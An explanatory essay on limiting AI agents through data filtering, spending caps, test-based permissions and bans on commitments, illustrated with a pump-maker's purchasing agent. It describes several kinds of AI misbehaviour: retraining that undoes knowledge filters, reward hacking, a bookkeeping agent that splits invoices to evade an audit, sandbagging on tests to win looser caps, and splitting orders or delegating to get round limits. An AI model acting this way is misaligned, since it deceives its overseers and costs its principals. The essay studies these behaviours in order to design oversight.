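When the models couldn't see the answer options together, filtering reduced their scores to roughly the level of guessing. When they could, the filtered models kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing with the strong filter, and half with the weak one. Some of that remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering hardly changed general performance, so it was selective, at least as measured by broad tests.

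O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, while methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Its effect wore off quickly even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

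O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect getting good training material to be harder than running more steps. Their models were also weak by current standards, and better attacks may exist.

The protection from filtering largely disappeared when the models were given the information at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers, and they gave each tested model the relevant abstract with the question. The filtered models performed well because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the information. The researchers point out that a person with a search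 engine could often find the same material without the model, in which case the model adds little danger.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Models trained without toxic text don't consistently resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. If so, filtering might remove the purchasing agent's knowledge of which suppliers are crooked, but it wouldn't remove its tendency to take whatever deal scores highest.

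### Finer filters and removable knowledge

Useful documents can contain small amounts of dangerous information, and a language model can learn from even those. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge such as biology.

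For the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens was equivalent to cutting the computing power used to learn medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. The model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss elsewhere. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though the largest was still small by current standards.

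Other researchers let the model learn the subject but confine that knowledge to parts of the model they can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this with biology in a model with 254 million parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp into separate modules of an 800-million-parameter model. A developer could give a vaccine researcher the virology module and withhold it from everyone else. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with repeated suppression of medical knowledge during training, and found the combination harder to reverse than filtering alone.

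It is less clear why filtered models resist retraining. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the *Deep Ignorance* models in a limited set of runs. They found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse without any change in either model's knowledge, so missing information alone doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

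### Why tools tend to become agents

Competition may also undo a restriction if the unrestricted version works better. Gwern makes this argument about "tool AIs", which only supply information and leave the decisions to people. Suppose the pump-maker's tool lists the best offers and the manager chooses among them. If her decisions take up half the time needed to place an order, even an infinitely fast tool can at most double the speed of purchasing. As the tool improves, her decisions make up more of the remaining time, and the firm has a growing incentive to let the tool place orders itself.

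Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to study and how to spend their computing power. His proof, which he calls trivial, is that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, and a principal who can't check an agent's goals may reasonably accept a slower tool. Gwern's argument is stronger as a prediction about firms with fast competitors than as advice to a pump manufacturer.

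An AI tool that only gives advice may even recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks an AI for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the AI itself. If the pump-maker asks how to save the most on bearings, the most accurate answer may be to put the AI in charge of buying them.

### More tools than anyone can check

Developers restore lost abilities on purpose when they give an agent a search engine, a calculator or access to a payment system. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models what happens to oversight as the number of tools grows.

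As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the evaluation covers only some of the qualities the principal cares about, and the agent has limited effort to divide among them. Each tool adds at least one quality that matters, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent copies the right figure from a spreadsheet into a payment. With *T* tools, and a fraction *α* of pairs that interact, the number of qualities is at least

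*N* = *T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of *T*. Wang and Huang assume that covering each quality costs at least some fixed amount. They prove that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than *T*², the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. They expect spending to lag in practice, because each new tool costs about as much to connect as the last one but more to test alongside all the earlier tools.

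They also claim to have proved that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls. That doesn't follow from their equations, in which a number *λ* measures how much of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation, and the rest comes from the principal's real priorities. The table assumes that a fifth of all pairs interact and that the firm checks one quality per tool. It also assumes that all qualities are equally valuable, that the reward for each checked quality matches its value, and that quality rises with the square root of effort.

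| Tools | Qualities | Share checked | Value lost, *λ* = 0.5 | Value lost, *λ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 71% | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5% | 21% |
| 50 | 295 | 17% | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% | 23% |

Coverage falls all the way down the table, but the loss rises and then falls. When the firm checks very little, the checks distract the agent from only a small part of its work, and it otherwise follows the firm's priorities. This is reassuring only if the agent does share those priorities. With *λ* closer to 1, the loss can become much larger. The model therefore supports caution about adding tools to an agent that works mainly for its score, but it doesn't show that every tool makes every agent worse.

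Wang and Huang also reject using one overall score, arguing that a single number conveys only one dimension of feedback. But a score equal to the firm's true long-run profit would give the agent the right incentive on every quality at once, and the main difficulty is measuring that profit.

They label two further claims as conjectures: that above some level of capability, an agent will start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that the principal may then become worse off as the agent becomes more capable. They assume that more capable agents produce work that is harder to check, and they haven't shown in general that there is a single threshold above which obstructing evaluation gains the agent more than it loses. They propose testing their main result by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities nobody rewards, but they report no such experiment.

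### A bookkeeper that has never heard of auditors

Suppose the pump-maker uses another AI agent to enter suppliers' invoices into its accounts. The developers have removed everything about auditing, inspection and fraud from the agent's training data, so it has no concept of an auditor. The firm keeps training the agent on feedback from its work.

The agent can match an invoice carefully against the order and the delivery note, which scores 0.6 points after a deduction for time, or it can guess, which scores 1 point if nobody objects and −4 if the entry comes back for correction. An auditor checks every entry of $1,000 or more and a random one in fifty of the smaller ones, and always spots a guess. The agent therefore learns to be careful on large entries, where guessing scores −4, and to guess on small ones, where guessing scores 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.90 on average.

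Sometimes an $1,800 invoice covers two deliveries, and the agent records it as two entries of $900. If it guesses the contents of both, there is about a 96% chance that neither comes back, and its average score for the invoice is 0.80. This is higher than 0.6, so training makes such splits more common. Eventually the agent splits most large invoices into entries below $1,000 and guesses their contents. To an accountant, this looks like a deliberate scheme to avoid the audit.

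The agent has learned only that some kinds of entry score better than others, much as a moth can evolve to look like bark without any idea of a bird. This is reward hacking. It isn't strategic in the sense used here, because the agent doesn't expect anyone to respond, but it produces the same accounts a strategic agent would. Removing the concept of an auditor couldn't prevent it, because the feedback already contained information about what the auditor checks.

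LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the same mechanism more generally. Training a model to please people trains it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, which can give it goals that nobody intended. Wang and Huang likewise require only that an agent behave as if it were maximising something. Consequence-invariant training would prevent goals from arising in this way because the agent would never receive the auditor's corrections, but it also couldn't learn from them when it made honest mistakes.

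The agent's lack of the concept still gives the firm some protection. Suppose the auditor circulates a memo saying she will now check every entry of $500 or more. An agent that understood the memo could switch to entries of $499 the same day. An agent without the concept keeps making entries of $900, and the auditor catches them until enough corrections have retrained the agent.

Changing the feedback would work better. If the auditor checks one entry in fifty regardless of size, and the agent loses more than 19 points for each guess she finds, careful work scores higher on average than guessing. Splitting an invoice then only gives her more chances to find a guess. If she notices only half of the guesses she checks, the penalty has to be more than 39 points.

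## Limiting permitted actions when the agent's ability is hidden

The firm can also cap what the purchasing agent may spend, without restricting its skills or knowledge. But somebody has to choose the cap, and the firm employs an agent partly because it doesn't know how much to spend.

### Why a more biased agent gets less discretion

In 1977 Bengt Holmström modelled a principal who can't see the situation she is in and delegates to an agent that can. She also can't promise payments that depend on what the agent does. As Alonso and Matouschek (2008) explain in *Optimal delegation*, she can then only choose which decisions to permit and let the agent pick the one it prefers. Each decision she adds lets the agent make more use of what it knows, but also gives it more room to follow its own preferences.

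A principal rarely does best by permitting every action. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* proves that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent's values almost exactly match hers. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) reports that economists have used Holmström's theory of delegation to explain managers' spending caps, ceilings on regulated prices and maximum tariffs in trade agreements.

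Suppose the pump-maker needs to spend between nothing and $10,000 on bearings each week, and every amount is equally likely. Call the need *θ*, measured on a scale where $10,000 is 1. The agent can work out *θ* from the stock records and the order book, but the manager can't. Every discounted bearing adds to the agent's score, so it always wants to spend *b* more than the firm needs. If it spends *a*, the firm's loss is (*a* − *θ*)² and the agent's loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)². Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use this model in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a paper marked as preliminary.

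Without a cap, the agent overspends by *b* every week, and the firm's loss is *b*². With a cap *k*, it spends *θ* + *b* until it reaches the cap and *k* from then on, so it hits the cap in every week when the need is above *k* − *b*. Moving the cap changes spending only in those weeks. The firm spends the same amount in all of them, and with squared losses the best single amount is the average need. Needs in those weeks run from *k* − *b* to 1, so the average is (1 + *k* − *b*)/2. Setting this equal to *k* gives

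*k* = 1 − *b*

for any bias up to 0.5. The firm's expected loss is then *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss without a cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

A more biased agent hits a given cap in more weeks, including weeks when the firm needs less. The average need in those weeks is therefore lower, and so is the best cap. At a bias of 0.5 the agent wants to spend at least $5,000 every week, so under a $5,000 cap it spends exactly that. The manager could place the same order herself without knowing that week's need, with the same loss of 0.0833. An agent with a bias between about 0.29 and 0.5 is therefore worse than no agent without a cap, but better than no agent under the best cap.

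With a bias of 0.25, a cap of $7,500 cuts the loss by a third, but it changes the agent's spending in only half of weeks. In the other half, when the firm needs less than $5,000, the agent stays below the cap and still overspends by the full $2,500. When the need is between $5,000 and $7,500, the cap reduces the overspending. When the need is above $7,500, the cap makes the firm spend too little.

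A penalty on spending would work better than a cap if the firm knew the bias and could change the agent's score. If the score fell by 2*b* for every unit spent, the agent would minimise (*a* − *θ* − *b*)² + 2*ba* by choosing *a* = *θ*, which is what the firm needs. Even a poor estimate of the bias would do. If the true bias is 0.25, the penalty beats the best cap as long as the estimate is within 0.2 of the truth. But the penalty works by correcting the agent's goal, so it fails if the agent pursues something other than its score. A cap enforced by the payment system would still reject a $9,000 order.

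### Fixed amounts, gaps and shared budgets

Holmström proved that a cap is at least as good as any other set of permitted amounts when needs are uniformly distributed, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant, as Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*. Alonso and Matouschek show that a simple range of permitted decisions remains best in more general settings if the two sides' preferences are close enough. Otherwise, the principal can do better than a simple range.

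For example, suppose the firm only ever needs to spend nothing, $5,000 or $10,000, and the agent prefers to spend $2,000 more than the firm needs (a bias of 0.2). The firm permits only those three amounts. When the firm needs nothing, the agent would like to spend $2,000, but the closest permitted amount is zero, so it spends nothing. It also spends the right amount in the other two cases. The restriction completely removes the harmful behaviour, although the agent is as biased as before. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, prove that this works as long as the bias is at most half the gap between neighbouring amounts.

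When the agent is more biased, the best menu still leaves out intermediate amounts, but the agent overspends in some cases. The Ally Principle, economists' rule that a less biased agent should get more discretion, can fail here. A small increase in bias usually leads the principal to raise all the permitted amounts slightly and remove none. She is still always better off with the less biased agent.

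A principal who limits an agent's actions may also be better off if the agent knows less. In the earlier example, needs are spread evenly from 0 to $10,000. This time the agent can tell only whether the week's need is above or below $5,000, its bias is just under 0.25, and the firm permits orders of $2,500 and $7,500. In a low week the agent expects a need of $2,500 and would like to spend just under $5,000, so it picks $2,500, the closer option. In a high week it picks $7,500. The firm's loss is 0.021, half its loss under the best cap with a fully informed agent. An informed agent with the same two options would choose $7,500 whenever the need was above roughly $2,500. Anesi and Seidmann show that for every intermediate bias, some less informed agent serves the principal better.

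That conclusion changes if the agent has to make an effort to find out what the firm needs. An agent with little discretion has little reason to check the stock records, because it can't do much with what it learns. Ball and Gao find that when the agent's bias is small, the best menu of permitted orders has a cap and also a gap around the order the agent would place without checking. The gap gives the agent more reason to check. With an unbiased agent, the gap would rule out the order the firm would want if the agent had learned nothing. A slightly biased agent would place a slightly higher order without checking, so the firm loses less by banning that order. For some levels of effort needed to check, the firm therefore prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one.

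Kleiner considers agents that make several decisions at once. Suppose the firm buys bearings and seals, its needs for the two are independent, and the agent wants to overspend on each by two-thirds of the full range. Separate limits would leave the agent no choice but to spend $5,000 on each. Kleiner shows that the firm should instead fix the total, here $10,000, and let the agent divide it. The agent then gives bearings half the budget plus half the difference between the two needs. Its bias cancels out because it is the same for both goods. The loss per purchase falls from 0.083 to 0.042, however biased the agent is. If the agent overvalues bearings more than seals, the difference in bias will distort the split. Kleiner builds on Frankel, who proved that a suitable limit on the total brings the result per decision close to the principal's ideal as the number of independent decisions grows.

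### An agent that pretends to be weak

So far the firm has known what its agent can do, but Bergemann and colleagues consider a principal who doesn't. In their model, an agent of ability *c* can't take any action above *c*. In the pump-maker's case, an agent of ability 0.6 might be unable to put together an order above $6,000 because large orders involve several suppliers and import paperwork. The firm knows how bias varies with ability but doesn't know its own agent's ability, so it tests the agent and sets a cap according to the score.

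A strong agent can get test questions wrong on purpose, which is called sandbagging, but a weak agent can't give answers it doesn't have. A test score therefore shows only the minimum ability an agent has, and an agent with a low score may still be strong.

| Agent | Ability | Bias | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Strong | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The weak agent's bias alone would justify a cap of $9,000, but the agent can't spend more than $6,000. The strong agent's bias calls for a cap of $5,500. If the firm announces these caps, the strong agent will deliberately score like the weak one to get a limit of $6,000 instead of $5,500, which lowers its expected loss from 0.243 to 0.205.

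Sandbagging does very little damage here, raising the firm's loss from the strong agent only from 0.081 to 0.082. This is because the firm caps low scorers at $6,000, even though a truly weak agent could never exceed that amount. Without this cap, the disguised agent would overspend by $4,500 every week, for a loss of 0.20. Bergemann and colleagues always set the cap no higher than the ability an agent has demonstrated. This does no harm if an agent shows its full ability, and it reduces what an agent can gain by hiding it.

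### How bias changes with ability

If the firm wants no agent to gain by sandbagging, a higher score must never lead to a lower cap. Proposition 3 of *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* gives the best caps that meet this condition. These caps depend on how bias changes with ability.

Suppose bias falls as ability rises, as it might if more capable systems came to share human values. If the weak agent has a bias of 0.45 and the strong one a bias of 0.1, their ideal caps are 0.55 and 0.9. The strong agent benefits from showing its ability because it then gets the looser cap. The weak agent would also benefit from that cap but can't pass the test for it. The firm therefore does as well as if it could observe ability and bias directly, and the right policy is to give high scorers more freedom.

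Now suppose bias rises with ability. Then testing gains the firm nothing, and it does equally well with one cap for every agent. When agents vary continuously in ability and some would exceed their ideal caps, the best common cap satisfies

(1 − *k*)² = average of *b*² among agents able to spend more than *k*

For example, if an agent is equally likely to have ability 0.8 and bias 0.3 or ability 1 and bias 0.45, the ideal caps are 0.7 and 0.55, and the best single cap is about 0.62. In the earlier example, with weak and strong agents equally common, the best single cap is 0.6. A lower cap would improve results slightly with strong agents but make them much worse with weak ones. A cap below 0.6 would be better only if more than about 78% of agents were strong.

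Rising bias doesn't always create a reason to sandbag. The ideal cap is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*, where *c* is the agent's ability and *b* is its bias. If the weak agent has ability 0.6 and bias 0.1, and the strong one has ability 0.8 and bias 0.2, the ideal caps are 0.6 and 0.8, so the strong agent gets the looser cap even though it is more biased. The firm can match the full-information result whenever the ideal cap never falls as ability rises.

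Bias may also rise and then fall as ability increases. Suppose weak, middling and strong agents are equally common, with abilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and biases of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.1. Their ideal caps are 0.6, 0.55 and 0.9. A middling agent would imitate a weak one to get the higher cap, so the firm gives both a cap of 0.6. It can still give the strong agent 0.9, because no other agent can pass the hardest test. Economists call this "ironing". The firm sets a constant cap where the ideal cap would fall as ability increases, and can follow the ideal elsewhere. A test score is then useful only if it separates agents who get different caps. Here, the firm needs a hard test that identifies the strongest agents, but doesn't need one that separates the other two.

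### Permissions that depend on test scores

Bergemann and colleagues quote safety policies that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025. All three make deployment depend on evaluations and require stronger safeguards for more capable models. A model whose objective favored fewer restrictions would have a reason to score low under such a policy, as the strong purchasing agent did. If bias rises with ability and models sandbag whenever it benefits them, Proposition 3 implies that the developer would do just as well by treating all models alike. That is a strong condition, though, and score-based rules still work on models that perform as well as they can in tests. The rules are also meant to prevent misuse by people, which the paper's model leaves out.

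A model can in effect sandbag without understanding the policy. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or withdraw models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models may be those that misbehave only where nobody looks.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers to test whether sandbagging can be detected. One team prepared five language models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers check that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

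In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three harmless models for sandbaggers. The sandbaggers were hardest to detect when the first team had trained them to copy the outputs of a weaker model. This supports the assumption that strong agents can imitate weak ones, although these models underperformed only because researchers trained them to.

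In a second phase, the testers could also train the models, and they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less to a firm setting permissions than to someone trying to identify models that sandbag, because the firm needs to know how much its agent can do. The higher score is the better guide to that, whether or not the agent was hiding anything. If a tester could always bring out an agent's full ability, the strong purchasing agent couldn't get the weak one's cap by pretending to be weak, and the firm could use the ideal caps even when bias rises with ability.

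Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to restore than those a model hides for its own reasons. Training on tests where the models weren't sandbagging didn't restore them. Both sandbagging models also came from the same base model, and every test question had a clear right answer. Bergemann and colleagues cite later work in which models resisted reinforcement learning by not trying the behaviour the training was meant to bring out.

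*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes statistical tests that use only a model's behaviour to distinguish sandbagging from real incompetence, for evaluators who can't inspect or train the model. Such tests rely on a difference in behaviour, which is very small when a model closely copies a weaker one.

### When the firm doesn't know the bias

Proposition 3 assumes that the firm knows how bias varies with ability. A developer that could measure the bias of strong models that well would already have solved much of its problem. In practice it may have to guess. Suppose the firm believes that strong agents have a bias of 0.1 and gives them a cap of 0.9, when their bias is really 0.45. Its loss is 0.122, compared with 0.082 under a common cap of 0.6. If it makes the opposite mistake and holds well-aligned strong agents to 0.6, its loss is 0.027 instead of 0.009. With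 these numbers, the first mistake adds more than twice as much to the firm's loss as the second.

Bergemann and colleagues also study agents that are all fully capable but differ in bias, where any agent can claim to have any bias. The firm can't do better than a single cap of 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided no agent's bias exceeds that cap. If half the agents have a bias of 0.1 and half have 0.45, the cap is 0.67. An agent known to have the average bias of 0.275 would get a cap of 0.725, so uncertainty about bias is by itself a reason for a tighter limit.

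With the right cap, some uncertainty about the agent's bias can nevertheless leave the firm better off. An agent with a known bias of 0.4 produces a loss of 0.0747. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the average bias is the same but the expected loss falls to 0.0726. The cap limits the loss from the more biased agent, while the less biased one uses its discretion well. Without a cap, the same uncertainty would raise the loss from 0.16 to 0.17. The firm would still benefit from finding out which agent it had, because setting a separate cap for each would reduce the average loss to 0.0687.

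### Getting round the cap

A cap on each order does nothing if the agent can split its orders. An agent that has a $7,500 limit and needs $9,000 of bearings can place two orders for $5,750 each, spending the same $11,500 it would have spent without a cap. The limit therefore has to apply to total spending over a period, and to every agent that spends on the firm's behalf.

An agent could get around a limit on its actions by passing part of the job to ten other agents, each with the same limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a design in which an agent that delegates part of a task hands over only the permissions that part requires. Permissions would cover particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a dataset, and not just access to a whole tool. If monitoring detected suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel permissions all the way down the chain of delegation.

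The manager can also undermine the cap herself. Kleiner points out that in a week when the firm needs $10,000, both the manager and the agent would prefer to spend more than $7,500. But if she raises the limit whenever the agent reports an emergency, it will report one every week. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a principal who can only partly bind herself to a decision rule. They find that a simple threshold is still best when the bias is small, for any smooth distribution of situations.

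### Harms that a spending cap misses

In the model, actions differ only in size, and harm grows smoothly with the distance between the action and what the firm needs. Some of the purchasing agent's mistakes don't fit these assumptions. Bad steel at $6 a bearing uses less of the budget than good steel at $8, so a spending cap doesn't discourage the agent from buying it and may make it more attractive.

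Some harms begin only when an order exceeds a certain size. Suppose the bank withdraws the firm's credit if it places an order above $7,000. With a bias of 0.25 and the usual cap of $7,500, the agent would exceed that threshold in 55% of weeks. Lowering the cap to $7,000 prevents this and raises the ordinary loss only from 0.0417 to 0.0423. Small changes to a cap near its best value raise the ordinary loss very little, so a firm that knows of such a threshold should set its cap no higher than that.

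There may also be a threshold for spending too little. If the production line stops whenever the firm spends at least $2,000 too little, lowering the cap from $7,500 to $7,000 doubles the frequency of stoppages, from 5% to 10% of weeks. The firm then has to compare the cost of a stoppage with the cost of losing its credit, and knowing the agent's bias doesn't help it estimate either. A spending cap also won't stop a $400 payment to a supplier under sanctions. To prevent that, the firm needs a list of approved suppliers.

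## Forbidding commitments, and which ones to allow

The pump-maker can limit what its purchasing agent does today with a spending cap and a list of approved suppliers. It might also want to ban the agent from committing today to what it will do next week, because an agent that can bind itself can also bind the firm, for example to a boycott that stops the firm's own production line.

### Threats and promises

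The standard vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat is a commitment to take an action that hurts both sides if the other side does a particular thing. A promise is a commitment to reward the other side by doing something against one's own interest. An agent that says it will buy elsewhere because a competitor really is cheaper is making neither a threat nor a promise, since it would buy elsewhere anyway.

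Schelling observed that someone who makes a threat has to carry it out when it fails, whereas someone who makes a promise has to keep it when it succeeds. An agent that expects its threats to work therefore has little reason to keep them small. If it threatens to bankrupt a supplier and the supplier gives in, the agent spends nothing, but it has to pay a promised bonus every time the promise works.

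### Dividing ten units

Suppose the pump-maker and a supplier can develop a new bearing together for a total profit of 10 units. Each firm sends an agent, which can either accept an even split or demand 8 units. If both demand 8, the talks fail after both firms have paid for tools, and each firm loses 10 units.

| Pump-maker's agent | Supplier's agent | Pump-maker gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
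| Accepts | Accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Demands | Accepts | 8 | 2 |
| Accepts | Demands | 2 | 8 |
| Demands | Demands | −10 | −10 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the pump-maker's agent binds itself to demand 8 and the supplier's agent hears about it in time, the supplier's agent can choose only between 2 and −10, so it takes the 2. The supplier's agent can do the same to the pump-maker, so each side gains by committing first.

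If neither agent has heard from the other, committing is a gamble. The pump-maker gains 3 units if the supplier's agent is still free to give way (8 instead of 5), but loses 12 if the supplier's agent has already committed (−10 instead of 2). Committing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other agent has committed is below one in five. If both agents judge the chance to be lower than that and commit, their firms lose a total of 20 units on a project that would otherwise have earned them 10.

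### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this pressure could push advanced AI systems into disastrous commitments. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, however unfair, unless giving in would invite too many other threats. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does.

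Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on the date. For example, a supplier's commitment on Tuesday has no effect on an agent that commits on Wednesday without having heard of it. Each agent has a reason to commit before it learns much, although both would do better if they waited and thought.

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even capable agents to commit before they are wise enough to foresee the collision and choose a better commitment. He imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These two mathematical definitions of a fair division sometimes give different results, so when the systems meet years later, each regards the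 other's reasonable request as an attack, and they go to war.

Another objection is that people seldom fight over threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo thinks people are partly protected by being bad at commitment. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat would have been much more serious if she could have bound herself to carry it out. An AI system might do this by changing its own code. He also points out that people do make brutal threats where no authority can stop them. He is unsure how serious the problem is, and describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

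Making commitments conditional is a better response to the race. The pump-maker's agent could commit to accept an even split from anyone who accepts one, and to answer a demand for 8 with its own demand one time in five. A supplier that knows about this policy has no reason to demand 8, because it would average 4.4, less than the 5 it would get by accepting an even split. If the supplier demands 8 anyway, the pump-maker averages −0.4, when it could have had 2 by giving in.

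A conditional commitment still has to specify what counts as a fair offer, and two agents may disagree about that. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a forum post from April 2025, proposes punishments that grow with the size of the disagreement. With the ten units, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves. It then destroys another half unit of the other's share for every unit by which it ends up short of its own demand. If both demand 5.1, each ends up with 4.7, a small loss, but if both demand 6, each ends up with only 2.

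The post's author later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent following this rule could gain by adding an exception for opponents that committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. Punishing such an opponent leaves the agent worse off and can't have deterred the opponent from committing. But if enough agents make this exception, opponents that blindly commit to extreme demands do well, and the race starts again.

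### What a ban protects and what it gives up

Blind commitments are riskier for the pump-maker if its agent's score doesn't reflect the firm's full loss. Suppose the firm loses 10 units in a collapse but the agent's score drops by only 4. The agent will then commit whenever it thinks the chance of a collision is below one in three, while the firm wants it to commit only below one in five. At a chance of 30%, the firm gets an average of 2.6 units if the agent commits and 4.1 if it waits, so a ban on blind commitments prevents an average loss of 1.5 units.

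The ban also reveals to the supplier that the pump-maker's agent will give way. If the supplier's agent can still commit, it demands 8, and the pump-maker gets 2 every time. Without the ban, suppose each agent is equally likely to commit first, and the other usually hears in time. When it does, the pump-maker gets 8 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 5. If a fraction *c* of all negotiations end in a collision, its overall average is 5 − 15*c*. This is more than 2 if fewer than one in five negotiations end in a collision, so a ban on one side makes sense only if the agents are reckless enough to collide more often than that.

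Banning commitments by both sides, perhaps by law, would stop the supplier from exploiting the pump-maker. But it wouldn't guarantee an even split, because an agent that expects the other to accept still does better by demanding 8. In one equilibrium, each agent demands 8 one time in five, so the talks fail 4% of the time and each firm averages 4.4.

Commitment could solve this problem. Suppose both firms sign a contract that fines either of them 4 units for demanding 8. Demanding now earns at most 4, so both agents accept and each firm gets 5. A complete ban would forbid this contract along with the boycott. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might bind themselves, makes the same point about countries. According to standard theories of international relations, wars are hard to avoid indefinitely mainly because countries have no reliable way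 to bind themselves to peace, even when they would all prefer it. A binding treaty would also save the money countries spend on weapons and on watching one another.

### The delegate who can't say yes

Schelling noticed that a negotiator with no authority to concede can be in a stronger position than one with full powers. If the supplier knows that the pump-maker's agent can't sign any deal worth less than 5 units, it gains nothing by demanding 8, because the agent would have to refuse and the supplier would lose 10. Similarly, a purchasing agent whose payment system rejects any price above $8 can't be persuaded to pay $9, so a supplier that can afford to sell at $8 may as well do so.

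Here the firm has made the commitment, and the agent has only lost an option. This suggests that the pump-maker could forbid the agent to commit and keep that power for the manager, who bears more of the consequences. She would have to choose the limit carefully, because the firms can still reach a deal if both refuse to take less than 5, but the talks collapse as before if both refuse to take less than 8. The limit also has to be known and hard to change. A supplier that expects the manager to approve a worse deal when called will wait for her to do so.

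### Committing without a contract

A firm can stop its agent from signing penalty clauses, but the agent can still bind itself without a contract, for example through its reputation. Suppose the agent refuses to give way to one supplier and loses 10 units when it could have gained 2. If later suppliers hear about this and let it take 8 units per deal instead of 5, it recovers the 12-unit difference after four deals and comes out ahead from the fifth. Reputation can also protect the firm, since an agent that expects to meet many suppliers has a reason not to give in to the first one that bullies it.

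An agent can also commit by doing something it can't undo, as a driver in Chicken does by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Suppose the supplier's preferred terms require the pump-maker to pay for the tools. If the agent spends its tool budget on other parts on Thursday, making only purchases it's permitted to make, it can't accept those terms on Friday. To prevent this, the firm would have to forbid ordinary actions whenever their purpose is to remove an option, and it usually can't see an agent's purpose. The ban would also have to cover any successor the agent builds or hires.

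Commitments are hardest to ban when an agent can make them without an outside device. Most models of decision-making assume that an agent picks the best action given what it has learned. An *updateless* agent instead picks a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might face. It judges the policy by how well it does on average across those situations, as seen from before the agent learned which one it was in. It then follows the policy even when a different action would now be better.

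Suppose the supplier's agent can predict how the pump-maker's agent will respond to a demand, and commits to a demand only if that would be profitable. An agent that takes the best action at each moment gives way to every such commitment and always gets 2. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that does best overall, which here is never to give way. Suppliers that predict this accept an even split, so the agent gets 5. If a small proportion of suppliers demand 8 regardless, the agent refuses them too and loses 10 each time, because refusing is part of that policy. It behaves as if it had signed a contract to refuse, but without one, so the firm can't prevent this by forbidding contracts.

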